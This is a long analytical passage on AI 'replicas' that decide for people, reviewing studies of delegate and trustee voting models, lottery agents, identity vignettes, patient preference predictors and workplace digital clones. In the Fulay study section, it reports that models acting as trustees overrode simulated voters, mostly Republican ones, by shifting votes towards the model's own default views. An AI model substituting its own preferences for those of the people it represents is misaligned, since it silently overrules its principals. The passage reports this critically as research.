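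This was an easy test. The replicas took over only the criticisms, so each person's own opinion still reached the drafting model. Unusual criticisms also tended to have little effect on that model's drafts, and when someone's input doesn't affect the result, almost any replica of her looks faithful. Similarly, if four members of a five-person loan committee always agree, a replica of the fifth could vote at random without changing any result. The definition guards against this by requiring a comparison across many procedures, but the experiment used only one. Another model estimated how far each person would agree with the final statement, so the volunteers never said whether the replicas had represented them. Jarrett and colleagues recommend such replicas for simulating group decisions, not for replacing people in real ones.

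### Trustees built on purpose

In the experiments by Fulay and colleagues, the base model supplied the scores. It rated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for each voter on a scale from 0 to 100. In the simpler version, described earlier, the short term has a weight of α and the long term a weight of 1 − α. In the other version, the model rated six successive periods of five years, and the total was

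U = u₀ + α · u₁ + α² · u₂ + … + α⁵ · u₅

The weight α has opposite meanings in the two versions, so a far-sighted trustee has an α near 0 in the simpler one and near 1 in the other.

Two of the simulated voters show how much depends on this weight. Maria is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare, which fitted her political views. As her trustee, it rated a "yes" at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a "no" at 75 and 50. The trustee votes "yes" if

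55α + 70(1 − α) > 75α + 50(1 − α)

which is true whenever α is below 0.5. So the trustee's vote depends on how much Maria's near future counts, and a real Maria could at least be asked about that.

Margaret, another Republican, is in poor health and supports her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she might oppose a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it rated a "yes" at 85 and 90, and a "no" at 50 and 40. "Yes" scores higher whatever the value of α, so the trustee would vote the same way however patient Margaret was.

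The trustee has not found a mistake in Margaret's thinking. She may know that the pension would help her and still believe that the government shouldn't provide it. The prompts have the model rate how much a policy would benefit her, whereas she was voting on what the country should do. An ideal adviser would understand what self-reliance means to her, but the model's explanation of its ratings mentions only her money and her health.

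Fulay and colleagues compared the two roles on ten contested issues and five on which experts largely agree. They also asked each model whether it would support each policy, with no voter in the prompt, and called the answer its default. On the contested issues, GPT-4o's delegate votes matched its default 63% of the time, and its trustee votes matched it 83% of the time when the long term counted most. Agreement rose by 11 to 15 points for the other three models. Averaged over the four models, support for increasing immigration to the United States rose from 59% to 92%.

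On the settled issues, most trustee votes moved towards the experts' position. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues describe this as the potential benefit of a trustee, and the movement on contested issues as its drawback. But the models' defaults on the settled issues almost always matched the experts' position, so trustees may simply have moved towards the model's default on both kinds of issue. Only issues on which a model's default contradicts the experts could show which of the two trustees move towards, and the study had hardly any.

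The default doesn't explain every vote. Claude Sonnet opposed a higher minimum wage by default, yet 72% of its trustee votes supported one, compared with 64% of its delegate votes. Trustee votes also didn't always reflect a stable view of anyone's interests. As a trustee, GPT-4o-mini supported raising tariffs on most imports in 97% of its votes on that proposal, and supported keeping tariffs low in all of its votes on that one, though a voter can't benefit from both. Fulay and colleagues suspect that this model, the smaller of the two from OpenAI, was not capable enough to estimate benefits reliably.

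The change of role affected some voters far more than others. On the contested issues, agreement with the model's default rose from 19% to 62% for Republican profiles and fell from 92% to 86% for Democratic ones. It also rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000. Some of this shift may reflect a fair estimate of who would gain from public pensions and housing. But the trustee mostly overruled voters who had disagreed with the model, and they would have the most reason to ask whether the decisions reflected their judgment or the model's.

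The 100 voters are fictional profiles written by GPT-4o, so even the delegate votes are predictions that nobody can check against a real ballot. The study shows what models do when given a trustee's instructions, but not whether this serves anyone better or worse, because there was no real voter to accept or reject the vote.

### Real people's risky choices

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans choose between two lotteries 13 times and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Participants could receive a bonus from a lottery that one of the agents had chosen, so they had a reason to write good instructions. Later they made 13 new choices themselves, and the researchers scored the agents against those choices. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

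| What the agent received | Share of the person's new choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Instructions written by the person | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's first 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's first 13 choices | 74% |

People therefore conveyed their preferences slightly better by showing their choices than by describing them. Two well-chosen examples were enough to match the average participant's instructions. But the differences are small. An agent given all 13 choices matched only about one more of the new choices than an agent that knew nothing about the person.

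Ellis and Huang think people struggle to put their preferences into words. The participants' instructions averaged 239 characters and Claude's averaged 1,546. Agents given Claude's instructions did about as well as agents shown the participants' choices. But Claude was describing what people had done, whereas some participants may have described how they wanted to choose. A participant might tell the agent to always take the higher average payment, and then pick the safer lottery herself. An agent that follows her instructions would get a worse score, although it may have avoided a lapse she would regret. The experiment can't distinguish this case from vague instructions, because it counts every choice the participant made as correct.

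This score also doesn't show whether an agent has kept or removed a person's reversals, like Savage's in Allais's puzzle. Ellis and Huang fitted expected utility theory to each person's first 13 choices, using one number for the person's dislike of risk and allowing for random slips. The model matched 75% of the new choices, which was not significantly different from the rate for the agent that saw the same 13 choices. Yet the theory rules out reversals like Savage's, and three-quarters of the participants showed at least one reversal of that kind or its opposite. So a model that treats all such reversals as slips can predict people as well as an agent that is free to reproduce them.

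People who showed more reversals were harder to represent. Each reversal, up to four, lowered the match by 4.1 points for agents that followed written instructions and by 2.6 points for agents that saw choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are easier to act on than to explain. Random choosing would also produce reversals and make someone harder to predict, but it doesn't obviously explain why the match fell more for agents that followed written instructions. If Ellis and Huang are right, a replica built from an interview would lose the most accuracy for people whose choices depart most from textbook rationality.

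An agent given both a person's written instructions and her past choices must follow one or the other when they point to different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of such conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%, and the participants had no say in this. Whether an agent acts on what a person says she wants or on what she usually does can therefore depend on which company's model the builder uses.

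Participants also had to choose which of their two agents would act for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked it, which is not clearly better than chance. Of all participants, 82% picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but these expectations were often wrong. On average, those who chose the agent with their written instructions believed it was more accurate, when it was less accurate.

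They chose before seeing either agent decide anything, so their choice shows how well people can guess which kind of record represents them, not whether they would recognise their own decisions. If a bank offers the loan officer one replica built from her interview and another built from her old files, it should let her compare their unlabelled decisions before she chooses.

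## What people say counts as the same self

Even if the loan officer picks the more accurate replica, her colleagues and applicants may not accept it as her. Psychologists study such reactions with vignettes, short invented stories in which someone changes, and ask readers whether he is still the same person. The answers suggest which of the officer's habits people would miss, but they can't overturn the argument about copies, so they don't bear on whether a replica is literally her.

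### Losing a conscience and losing a memory

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, gave 148 Americans a story about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Each participant read one of five versions, which differed in what Jim had lost, and then rated the statement that the patient is still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree), with 4 as neutral.

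| What Jim lost | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No mental ability | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| Memories of his own life | 3.7 |
| His desires | 3.7 |
| His moral conscience | 4.8 |

Only the loss of Jim's conscience made readers lean, on average, towards saying that he was no longer Jim. When he lost his memory, which philosophers have often treated as the core of a person, they were still slightly inclined to say that he was Jim.

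In another experiment, 209 Americans imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0% (the same person) to 100% (completely different). Moral traits averaged 61% and personality traits 52%, while memories, desires and perception averaged between 38% and 40%. Removing empathy for people who suffer scored 64%, removing anxiety 54%, removing absent-mindedness 46%, and removing memories of commuting to work only 22%.

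By these ratings, people would see a replica without the officer's sympathy as less like her than one without her lapses of attention, though they would still count the missing lapses as a change. Strohminger and Nichols didn't ask about tiredness, which would probably count for less because it is a passing state, not a trait. The percentage scale is also a weaker test than the question about Jim, because someone can change a great deal and still be the same person.

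The pattern also holds for improvements. When 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years, they thought becoming honest would change his true self by 61%, compared with 39% for becoming better at planning and 32% for becoming better at multitasking. So a builder can probably make a replica more organised without much protest, but making it more principled would change people's sense of who the officer is.

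Traits that identify a person aren't necessarily the ones that people think make him who he is. When another 318 people imagined a man's soul moving into a new body, they rated his fingerprints the least likely of his traits to go with it. Similarly, a replica might reproduce the officer's most unusual answers, so that anyone could tell whose it was, and still lack what people value in her.

Taylor, Kalbach and Rose argue in a conference poster that a person's purpose, rather than their morality, directly affects these judgments. Their test cases included Stanley, a hacker of bad character who is injured in an accident. A poster is weak evidence against five published experiments, and the two explanations would be hard to separate in the officer's case. If she sees giving people a second start as the point of her job, taking away her leniency removes both a moral trait and a purpose.

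### Changes for the better

Phineas Gage's friends said he was "no longer Gage" after an accident changed him for the worse. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, asked what people would say if he had improved. Half of the 140 participants read about a kind Phineas who became cruel after the accident, and the other half read about a cruel Phineas who became kind. They then answered on a scale from 1 (he was the same person with some changes) to 7 (the original Phineas no longer existed).

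The average rating was 3.26 for the man who became cruel and 2.61 for the man who improved, a modest difference of 0.36 standard deviations. If we picked one reader at random from each group, the one who read about the man becoming cruel would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so both groups leaned towards saying he was still Phineas.

Tobia found a similar difference with a story of Parfit's. A young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants makes his wife promise to hold him to it, and in middle age he asks her to release him. In Tobia's reversed version, the young man wants to keep the land and the older man wants to give it away. With another 140 participants, the averages were 3.63 for the original story and 2.85 for the reversed one. Tobia gives the effect as 0.40 standard deviations, but this is approximate because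 the printed statistics don't quite agree with one another. (A t of 2.24 would give a p-value of about 0.027, not 0.019.)

The question about the nobleman also combined identity with authority, so participants couldn't judge the two separately. They could agree either that he was the same man and free to release his wife, or that he was a different man and not free to. The reversed story is an improvement only to readers who think he should give the land away.

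An improvement can still count as a large change. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of a research project, describes a 2016 study by Prinz and Nichols in which moral change, for better or worse, disrupted judgments of identity more than memory loss did. In the pill experiment, curing someone of paedophilia scored 70%, higher than taking away someone's empathy. Tobia found only that people resist a change for the better less than an equal change for the worse.

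People's judgments about who counts as the same self don't measure fidelity. Tobia discusses the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes Charlie, a man with a mental disability, highly intelligent, and the effect then wears off. Readers tend to see the intelligent Charlie as the same man, now able to show who he really is, but see his decline as a kind of death, even though he ends the novel much as he began it. Fidelity is the same in both directions, because if A's decisions match B's nine times in ten, B's match A's equally often.

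Tobia offers two interpretations of the effect. The first is that identity doesn't depend on whether a person changes for the better or worse. In that case, people's reactions to such stories are poor evidence about identity, and "no longer Gage" may be an exaggeration like "I'm not myself today". The second is that the direction of the change is part of what makes someone the same person, though Gage presumably remained his parents' son after he became unpleasant. Either way, people's acceptance of an improved replica partly reflects their opinion of the improvement.

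### Whose values are in the true self

Research on the "true self", the part of someone that people regard as most authentically theirs, suggests the same thing. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe experiments by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) in which adults said that another person's true self was morally good. Strohminger and Nichols add that whether people attribute a moral change to someone's true self depends on their own moral beliefs. A debt counsellor might therefore see the officer's leniency as part of her true self, while a strict banker might see it as a weakness that hides her good judgment, so the two would recognise different replicas as her.

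The bank could test for this with two altered replicas. One approves ten applicants the officer has consistently refused, and the other refuses ten she has consistently approved. Both match her on every other file, so they are equally faithful. If her colleagues say the generous replica is more like her, they are reporting which one they approve of, unless they know something about her that the files don't show.

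The officer's own endorsement is different because it rests on her own values. She may also find it easier to recognise herself in a flattering replica, but Tobia's experiments don't test this because his participants judged someone else.

### Expecting an AI to choose as you would

People can also accept a replica because they assume it decides as they do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested this assumption in January 2025 with 300 Americans. Participants made nine decisions about money, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on average when it acted for a human user. They had seen GPT-4o's instructions, which contained no information about the user, and they earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

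| Decision | People's average choice | Their prediction for the AI | The AI's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperation in a game where betraying the other player pays more | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine decisions, participants' average prediction of the AI's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Participants also projected their individual tastes onto the AI. For every ten extra tokens someone gave the stranger, they predicted the AI would give about 3.5 more, although everyone was predicting the same AI. They also did this for a decision they had not made themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. People who used AI more often didn't project noticeably less.

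He and colleagues work out what this does to delegation. Suppose that an AI makes the choice that suits the average person, and that θ is the distance between someone's own preferences and the average. If she lets the AI decide, she loses θ². But if she projects a share ρ of her own preferences onto it, she expects to lose only

(1 − ρ)² · θ²

With ρ = 0.4, near the middle of the experiment's estimates, she expects 36% of the true loss. She will therefore hand over some decisions she would have been better off studying herself. Someone with very unusual preferences can be safer than someone with slightly unusual ones, because even the underestimated loss is large enough to deter her from handing decisions over.

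GPT-4o is an old model, and a replica with the officer's record should match her better than a general assistant does. People could still project their own choices onto a better replica, because projection depends on the person predicting. In a later experiment, 300 other people projected to a similar extent when they predicted what human participants would choose. So if the officer says a replica would decide as she does, the bank should treat this as a guess until she has seen its decisions. Ellis and Huang's participants were also guessing when they picked an agent.

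### What people would hand over

People can believe that an AI shares their preferences and still not want it to act for them. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI agent to do if it could do all of it. The survey covered 45 tasks from nine areas of life, and each person judged one task from each area. People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. They were most willing to delegate travel and communication and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 32% of answers were "none".

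Trust in the AI had the strongest association with wanting it to do more. People who worried that their lives would become less fulfilling wanted it to do less. After allowing for trust and other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found that people who thought a task affected their long-term well-being or identity were no less willing to delegate it. But they asked about well-being and identity together, so the result is only a rough measure of whether people avoid delegating the decisions that define them. All the respondents had used AI, and 62% had a positive attitude to it, so the general public may be more reluctant to delegate.

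Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps control. One respondent wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". However, respondents explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 9% of the usable written answers. More of the support comes from the 26% in which they asked the AI both to help with the task and to carry it out.

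Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated what an adviser recommends from why. (This is Eunkyu Park, not the Park behind the interview-based agents.) They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. In one dilemma, someone has to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a person who puts caring for others above achievement, the replies were:

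- Go to the party, because being there shows that you care about your friend.
- Go to the party, because it shows competence and strengthens your reputation.
- Stay at home, because caring for your friend also means not overextending yourself.

Participants chose which of three advisers they would want to ask. The adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured received 40% of the choices. The other two both recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured. The one that gave the participant's own reasons received 31%, and the one that gave different reasons received 29%, a difference small enough to be chance. So when advisers recommended the same decision, there was no clear sign that people cared whether the reasons were their own.

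A replica's reasons matter even if people don't notice them. One replica of the loan officer might approve a former bankrupt to give him a second chance, as she would, and another might approve him because his income is high. The two replicas would disagree about a former bankrupt with a low income.

The 40% is harder to interpret. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that people like to hear an alternative argued from their own values. But participants never said what they would do in each dilemma; the researchers inferred it from the questionnaire. Someone who values friendship above achievement may still intend to stay at home and prepare, in which case the adviser counted as contradicting her actually agreed with her.

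Participants considered new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates. They refused all three advisers in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act for them in the same situations. Among those who would let one act, the three advisers were about equally popular, so the one built to share a person's values and recommend the matching decision had no clear advantage. However, the tasks were hypothetical, and participants couldn't see what the advisers would do in them. People with stronger priorities among their values were more likely to refuse help with advice or drafting, and they may have the most to lose from a replica that misrepresents them.

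### Asking for a copy or an improvement

None of these three studies asked people whether they would want a replica that copies them or one that improves on them. The written answers that Wheeler and colleagues collected are only weak evidence on this question. About 16% asked the AI to adapt to the person's preferences, history or circumstances, and 17% stressed accuracy, safety or reliability. People could ask for both, and many probably would as long as the two didn't conflict.

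A survey of the loan officer should therefore use cases where they conflict and ask about each habit separately, because she may want to lose one and keep another. Her answers would settle what she consents to, provided she had seen and understood what each version decides.

The bank could also survey her applicants. If most of them assume that a replica under her name keeps her leniency, the bank misleads them by removing it without telling them, even if she permits the change. But applicants' opinions can't make the replica faithful. Even if nine in ten said it was still her, the replica in the hundred-file test would still contradict her on 18 files that she had decided the same way twice.

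## Replicas proposed for patients and used at work

Unlike the loan officer, whom a tester can ask about those 18 files, a patient in a coma can't say whether she wants to stay on a ventilator, so someone else has to decide for her. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers were arguing about how to make such decisions long before anyone proposed a replica to help.

### What the patient would choose and what would be best for her

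Under the substituted judgment standard, a surrogate, usually a relative, tries to decide as the patient would if she were able to. A replica built to do this would be a delegate. Under the best interests standard, the surrogate or the doctor chooses what would be best for the patient, and a replica built for that purpose would be a trustee.

The standards can conflict. Suppose a man who needs full-time nursing has always said that he would rather die than use up his daughter's savings. A surrogate following substituted judgment would tell the doctors not to restart his heart, while one following best interests would think mainly about what his remaining months would be like for him. The law also varies from place to place. According to *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), doctors in Singapore must consider a patient's best interests when deciding about resuscitation,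 and needn't follow her written plan or her legally appointed proxy.

Relatives are not very good at substituted judgment. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed studies in which people said what treatment they would want in imaginary emergencies and their relatives tried to predict the answers. The relatives were right about 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed her wishes with them.

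Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid, the patient preference predictor, which would use large surveys to estimate what people of the patient's age, sex and background tend to want. Critics objected that such an estimate describes people like the patient rather than the patient herself. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalised version, a language model fine-tuned on material by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records, questionnaires and interviews. The family and doctors would describe the situation to the model and weigh its prediction of what she would want alongside everything else they know.

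Ideally the patient would agree to the replica while she was well and choose which material the builders could use. If she had not, a relative could consent for her, or the builders could use only what she had published. A hospital could run the model on its own computers so that her emails never left the building.

### How accurate a medical replica would have to be

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to critics of this proposal in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. The proposal is their own, and one of them, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors. They concede that nobody has yet finished and formally tested the language-model version. The closest existing system is a prototype that Georg Starke and colleagues built in 2025 with other machine-learning methods. Its accuracy reached 70.6%, compared with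 68% for relatives, but the relatives' figure comes from different patients answering different questions, so the gap doesn't establish that the prototype would beat them.

Relatives' accuracy is also a low standard. Earp and colleagues cite evidence that a predictor using only basic demographic facts could match it. A personalised model that reached 70% accuracy might therefore have gained very little from the patient's emails, just as the mega-study's replicas gained little from their 500 answers.

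Earp and colleagues hope for much more. They write that something like 85% accuracy would be far better than most relatives achieve, and take the figure from Park and colleagues' interview-based agents. But 0.85 was the agents' normalised accuracy. The agents matched people's survey answers 69% of the time, which is almost the same as the relatives' 68%. Nobody has adjusted the relatives' figure for patients who change their minds. If patients repeated their own choices 80% of the time, the relatives' normalised accuracy would also be

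0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85

Many of the survey questions had more than two possible answers, so matching 69% of the answers may be harder than matching 69% of decisions to accept or refuse treatment. A fair comparison would test the model and the relatives on the same patients and scenarios, and score both the same way.

In a critique written before they built the prototype, Starke and Ralf Jox warned that a fine-tuned model might fall back on the view most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem. Builders can choose how much of the model to retrain and for how long, and only experiments will show what works. The mega-study's replicas did stay close to the base model, though nobody had fine-tuned a separate model for each person. The error would be hard to notice at a bedside, because a common opinion about dying sounds plausible from almost anyone.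 Before trusting a prediction, the hospital should ask the base model the same question without the patient's material and compare the answers.

Rzepiński and colleagues set the standard too high by asking for certainty that a decision agrees with the patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reasonably answer that no relative can offer that. Other critics doubt that social media posts are good material for a replica, because people present a flattering version of themselves there and what they post may have little to do with how they want to die. Earp and colleagues reply that people also say what their families want to hear when they plan their care in advance. That is true, but it is a reason to distrust both sources and to prefer a private interview about medical choices to a decade of posts.

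### Pressure on families

A relative who disagrees with the model may feel that she has to prove it wrong. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that a family facing a painful choice will find a number hard to resist. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor optional, offer families counselling and leave people responsible for the decision. They also think disagreement could be useful. For example, it might help a son notice that he is asking for treatment his mother would have refused, because he can't face losing her. An anonymous reviewer of their article doubted that the predictor would remain optional in practice, since relatives may feel obliged to use it and staff may be upset when a family departs from it. Earp and colleagues accept this risk and suggest starting with small, closely watched trials.

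Heidi Mertes asked why anyone should build such a system when patients could write down their wishes. Earp and colleagues point out that decades of campaigns for advance directives, the documents that record these wishes, have had limited success. They cite a review by Morrison and colleagues that found no evidence that advance planning made people more likely to receive care that fitted their goals.

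Ballantyne and Style suggest combining the two approaches. The model would draft an advance directive while the patient was well, and she would correct any wrong predictions. This seems the best use of a medical replica, because if she later loses the ability to decide, her doctors will have a statement she has approved instead of a guess about her.

### Choices made in fear or ignorance

Schwan asked whether the predictor should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues favour the second. They describe a patient whose terror of needles would have made her refuse medicine through a drip. Now that she is unconscious, they argue, doctors should not withhold the medicine because of that fear. They would also disregard weakness of will and passing emotional states.

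This makes the predictor harder to test. Earp and colleagues propose asking people who can still make their own decisions what they would want in various scenarios, then counting how often the predictor agrees. The woman who is afraid of needles would refuse the drip, so a predictor that worked as intended would be marked wrong for recommending it. The tester would also have to ask her whether she would want doctors to ignore her fear if she were unconscious.

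It also weakens Earp and colleagues' reply to Starke and Jox, who argued that respecting a patient requires understanding her reasons. Earp and colleagues answered that a family that knows Grandpa wants no treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovery can respect his wish without knowing why he holds it. But nobody can tell whether a refusal comes from fear or from a settled value without knowing the reason for it.

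Ignorance raises the same problem, though Earp and colleagues do not discuss it. Suppose a woman has always refused ventilators because she believes that nobody comes off one. If she would have accepted a few days on a ventilator once she knew that many patients recover, the argument about needles suggests setting her refusal aside. Another woman may refuse because she can't bear to depend on a machine, and learning the recovery rates would not change her mind. If their records contain only the refusals, the predictor can't distinguish the two women.

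Earp and colleagues expect the model to give reasons. In their example, it cites a 1990 email in which John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like Jack's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. John's family can check that the email exists and judge how much it matters, but they can't tell whether it influenced the prediction, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an answer it reached in some other way.

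### An agent for planning care

Sim and colleagues tried a simpler system with 15 adults aged 41 to 68 who could still speak for themselves. Most had a life-limiting illness or had seen one in someone close to them. Each participant told a GPT-4o agent about their preferences and then worked through five scenarios about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which attempts to restart a stopped heart. In the mildest scenario, the person had a treatable infection. In the others, they had incurable cancer but felt fairly well, were bedbound after chemotherapy, needed costly nursing care, or had weeks to live while their relatives argued.

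The agent's decisions matched the participants' 86.7% of the time, which would be 65 of 75 decisions if everyone completed all five scenarios. This is well above the relatives' 68%, but the comparison favours the agent because each participant had just told it about the kind of decision it had to make. Some of the scenarios are also easy to guess. Most people would presumably want CPR during a treatable infection, and fewer would want it with weeks to live, so a model with no information about a participant could get many of the answers right.

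The participants disagreed about what such an agent should do. Some wanted it to help them think or to teach them about the choices they might face. Others wanted it to defend their wishes in a family dispute, or to make decisions for them with a human's approval. Sim and colleagues favour an advocate, which would learn someone's preferences over the years and represent those preferences when others discuss their care. Six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted to act for them. These people have the most to gain from a replica, but they also have nobody who could notice when it misrepresents them.

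### Clones that keep their donors' mistakes

At work, the person being copied is usually available, so her decisions are easier to compare with her replica's. Researchers in Ukraine and Finland did this with a system called Pi-Mind, short for "patented intelligence". They call the person a donor and the replica a clone. *Responsible cognitive digital clones as decision-makers* (Golovianko, Gryshko and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a clone that copies its donor's decisions, right or wrong, from one that corrects the donor's mistakes. The researchers chose to build the clone that keeps the mistakes because they thought other researchers had neglected it.

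If a donor can explain how she decides, she sets the weights herself. If she can't, the clone learns from examples, which leaves gaps. Suppose the loan officer refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income, but none of her past applicants came close to that limit. Many slightly different limits would fit her record equally well. Pi-Mind therefore adds a second program that searches for cases on which the donor and the clone disagree. The donor decides those cases, and the clone adjusts to match her.

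Golovianko, Gryshko and colleagues (2021), in *Towards digital cognitive clones for the decision-makers*, tested clones on a laboratory conveyor that stood in for airport baggage handling. They photographed trays of plastic balls and pills, some with a red heart representing a bomb. Three experts labelled the 2,198 images as dangerous or not, and a neural network learned to copy each expert. The table gives the results on the test images.

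| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone matched its expert | 92.05% | 99.53% | 95.66% |
| Clone was correct | 92.05% | 97.95% | 95.23% |
| Expert was correct | 95.45% | 98.41% | 99.55% |
| Expert was correct after the clone's advice | 97.27% | 98.86% | 99.77% |

These figures also reveal how many mistakes the clones copied. With only two labels, an expert and a clone who are both wrong must agree, and whenever they disagree exactly one of them is wrong. So if all the figures describe the same images,

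shared mistakes = (clone's error rate + expert's error rate − rate of disagreement) / 2

For the second expert this gives

(2.05 + 1.59 − 0.47) / 2 ≈ 1.59%

which is her whole error rate. Her clone repeated practically every mistake she made and added a few of its own. The third clone also repeated practically all of its expert's mistakes, and the first repeated about half.

It would be too quick to conclude that the clones had learned their experts' personal ways of judging. A heart half hidden under a ball may mislead anyone. The second and third experts made so few mistakes that they must have agreed with each other on at least

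100 − 1.59 − 0.45 = 97.96%

of the images, while the third expert's clone matched him on only 95.66%. His colleague was therefore a better copy of him than his clone was. The task left little room for individuality, and a test of that needs cases on which competent people disagree.

The baggage clones were less accurate than their experts, unlike most of Goldberg's equations. Those equations gained accuracy by combining scores consistently. The clones had to find the heart in a photograph, which people do very well, and the experts made few errors that a clone could remove.

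Golovianko and colleagues suggest that the clones could still give useful advice, since all three experts did slightly better on the test images after receiving it. But on a second set of images, one expert stayed at 95%, one rose from 97% to 98%, and one fell from 99% to 97.5%.

The researchers could also reduce the clones' accuracy to zero by altering images to fool them. On tampered images, the experts scored between 75% and 90% and the clones between 65.5% and 71%. After retraining on difficult artificial images, the clones improved to between 70% and 80%, but two of the three experts were still ahead. A bank that deployed the loan officer's replica would face a similar risk, because an applicant may be able to try a hundred versions of the same application on the replica, which would arouse suspicion if he tried it with her.

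### What "responsible" means for a clone

Golovianko and colleagues also put clones to work at a Ukrainian university, Kharkiv National University of Radio Electronics. From 2017 a clone of the rector ranked staff for bonuses using the weights he had given to different achievements. The researchers measured the result with an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of bonus increases that were right, and sensitivity, the share of deserved increases that people received:

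F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

In 2016, before the clone, precision was 0.35 and sensitivity 0.80, so the score was 0.49. By 2018 it was 0.96.

The improvement is much less impressive than it looks, because the researchers changed what they counted as correct. In 2016 they counted an increase as correct if the person's ranking had also risen. Once the clone was in use, the awards followed the rankings automatically, and the researchers counted an award as wrong only if someone appealed and won. The score of 0.96 therefore means that appeals overturned 19 of 428 awards. Neither score measures how closely the clone's decisions match those the rector would have made himself.

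The pandemic closed the campus in March 2020 while the rector was away on business. His administrators consulted the clone, which he had made for other purposes, about moving resources online, and completed the move in three working days. The clone's score of 0.95 again measures how few of the resulting orders the university later changed or cancelled, not whether the rector would have issued them.

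The university also used 23 clones of council members to rank job candidates, which cut the time each member spent on a candidate from ten minutes to one. Using the clones removed the meeting where members might have changed each other's minds. Burke complained that binding instructions put the decision before the discussion, and his complaint applies here too.

Golovianko and colleagues call these clones responsible, by which they mean that a clone takes over particular duties and behaves as its donor would, while the donor remains morally and legally answerable for what it does. This definition doesn't require the clone to be careful or fair. They measure responsibility by the share of duties that the donor hands over, which was 100% at the university and more than 85% in ordinary baggage inspection. A careless rector who delegated everything to an equally careless clone would also score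 100%. They also treat personal bias as a measure of responsibility, because they think it reflects how much someone cares about the consequences of a decision. That may be true of a bias towards caution, but personal bias can also include favouring one's friends.

The researchers leave questions of liability and ownership for later study. They also want future clones to capture how emotion affects each donor's decisions. An exact copy would have to include that influence, though a builder who wanted an improved replica would probably remove it.

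### Telling a chief executive from an AI

In 2024 Prithwiraj Choudhury of Harvard Business School, Bart Vanneste and Amirhossein Zohrehvand reported an experiment they called the Wade Test, after Wade Foster, chief executive of the software company Zapier. They trained an AI on Foster's past communications and asked his employees to tell its answers from his. The employees were right 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

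Employees rated answers as less helpful when they believed the answers came from the AI, whether or not they did. In a second experiment, members of the public rated the same message lower when it was labelled as AI. This is another reason to hide the source in the hundred-file test.

Like the test of DigiDan, the Wade Test measures imitation. To find out whether the AI decides as Foster does, the researchers would have needed to give both the same choices.

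### Executives' replicas in 2026

The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes how Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin issuer Circle, used Claude to build a replica of himself from his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. It began as a writing assistant. He was so impressed by how well it captured his thinking that he let his more than 1,000 employees talk to it, and they can now try ideas on it before bringing them to him.

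Allaire says that the replica answers questions and drafts text, and that he still makes the decisions. But if an employee drops an idea because the replica's response was unfavourable, the replica has in effect made the decision, and Allaire never finds out whether he would have liked the idea. He could check by reviewing a random sample of the ideas that employees dropped.

Sam Sidhu, the chief executive of Customers Bank, used a replica for part of the bank's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, according to IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader*. The replica spoke to investors on his behalf but did not run the bank. The Straits Times' *The CEO chatbot era is coming* relays a Financial Times report that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was helping to train and test an animated version of himself to talk to employees. The Wall Street Journal reported that he was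 building a separate agent to gather information from different levels of the company. That agent would be an assistant, since its job is to inform him rather than answer as he would.

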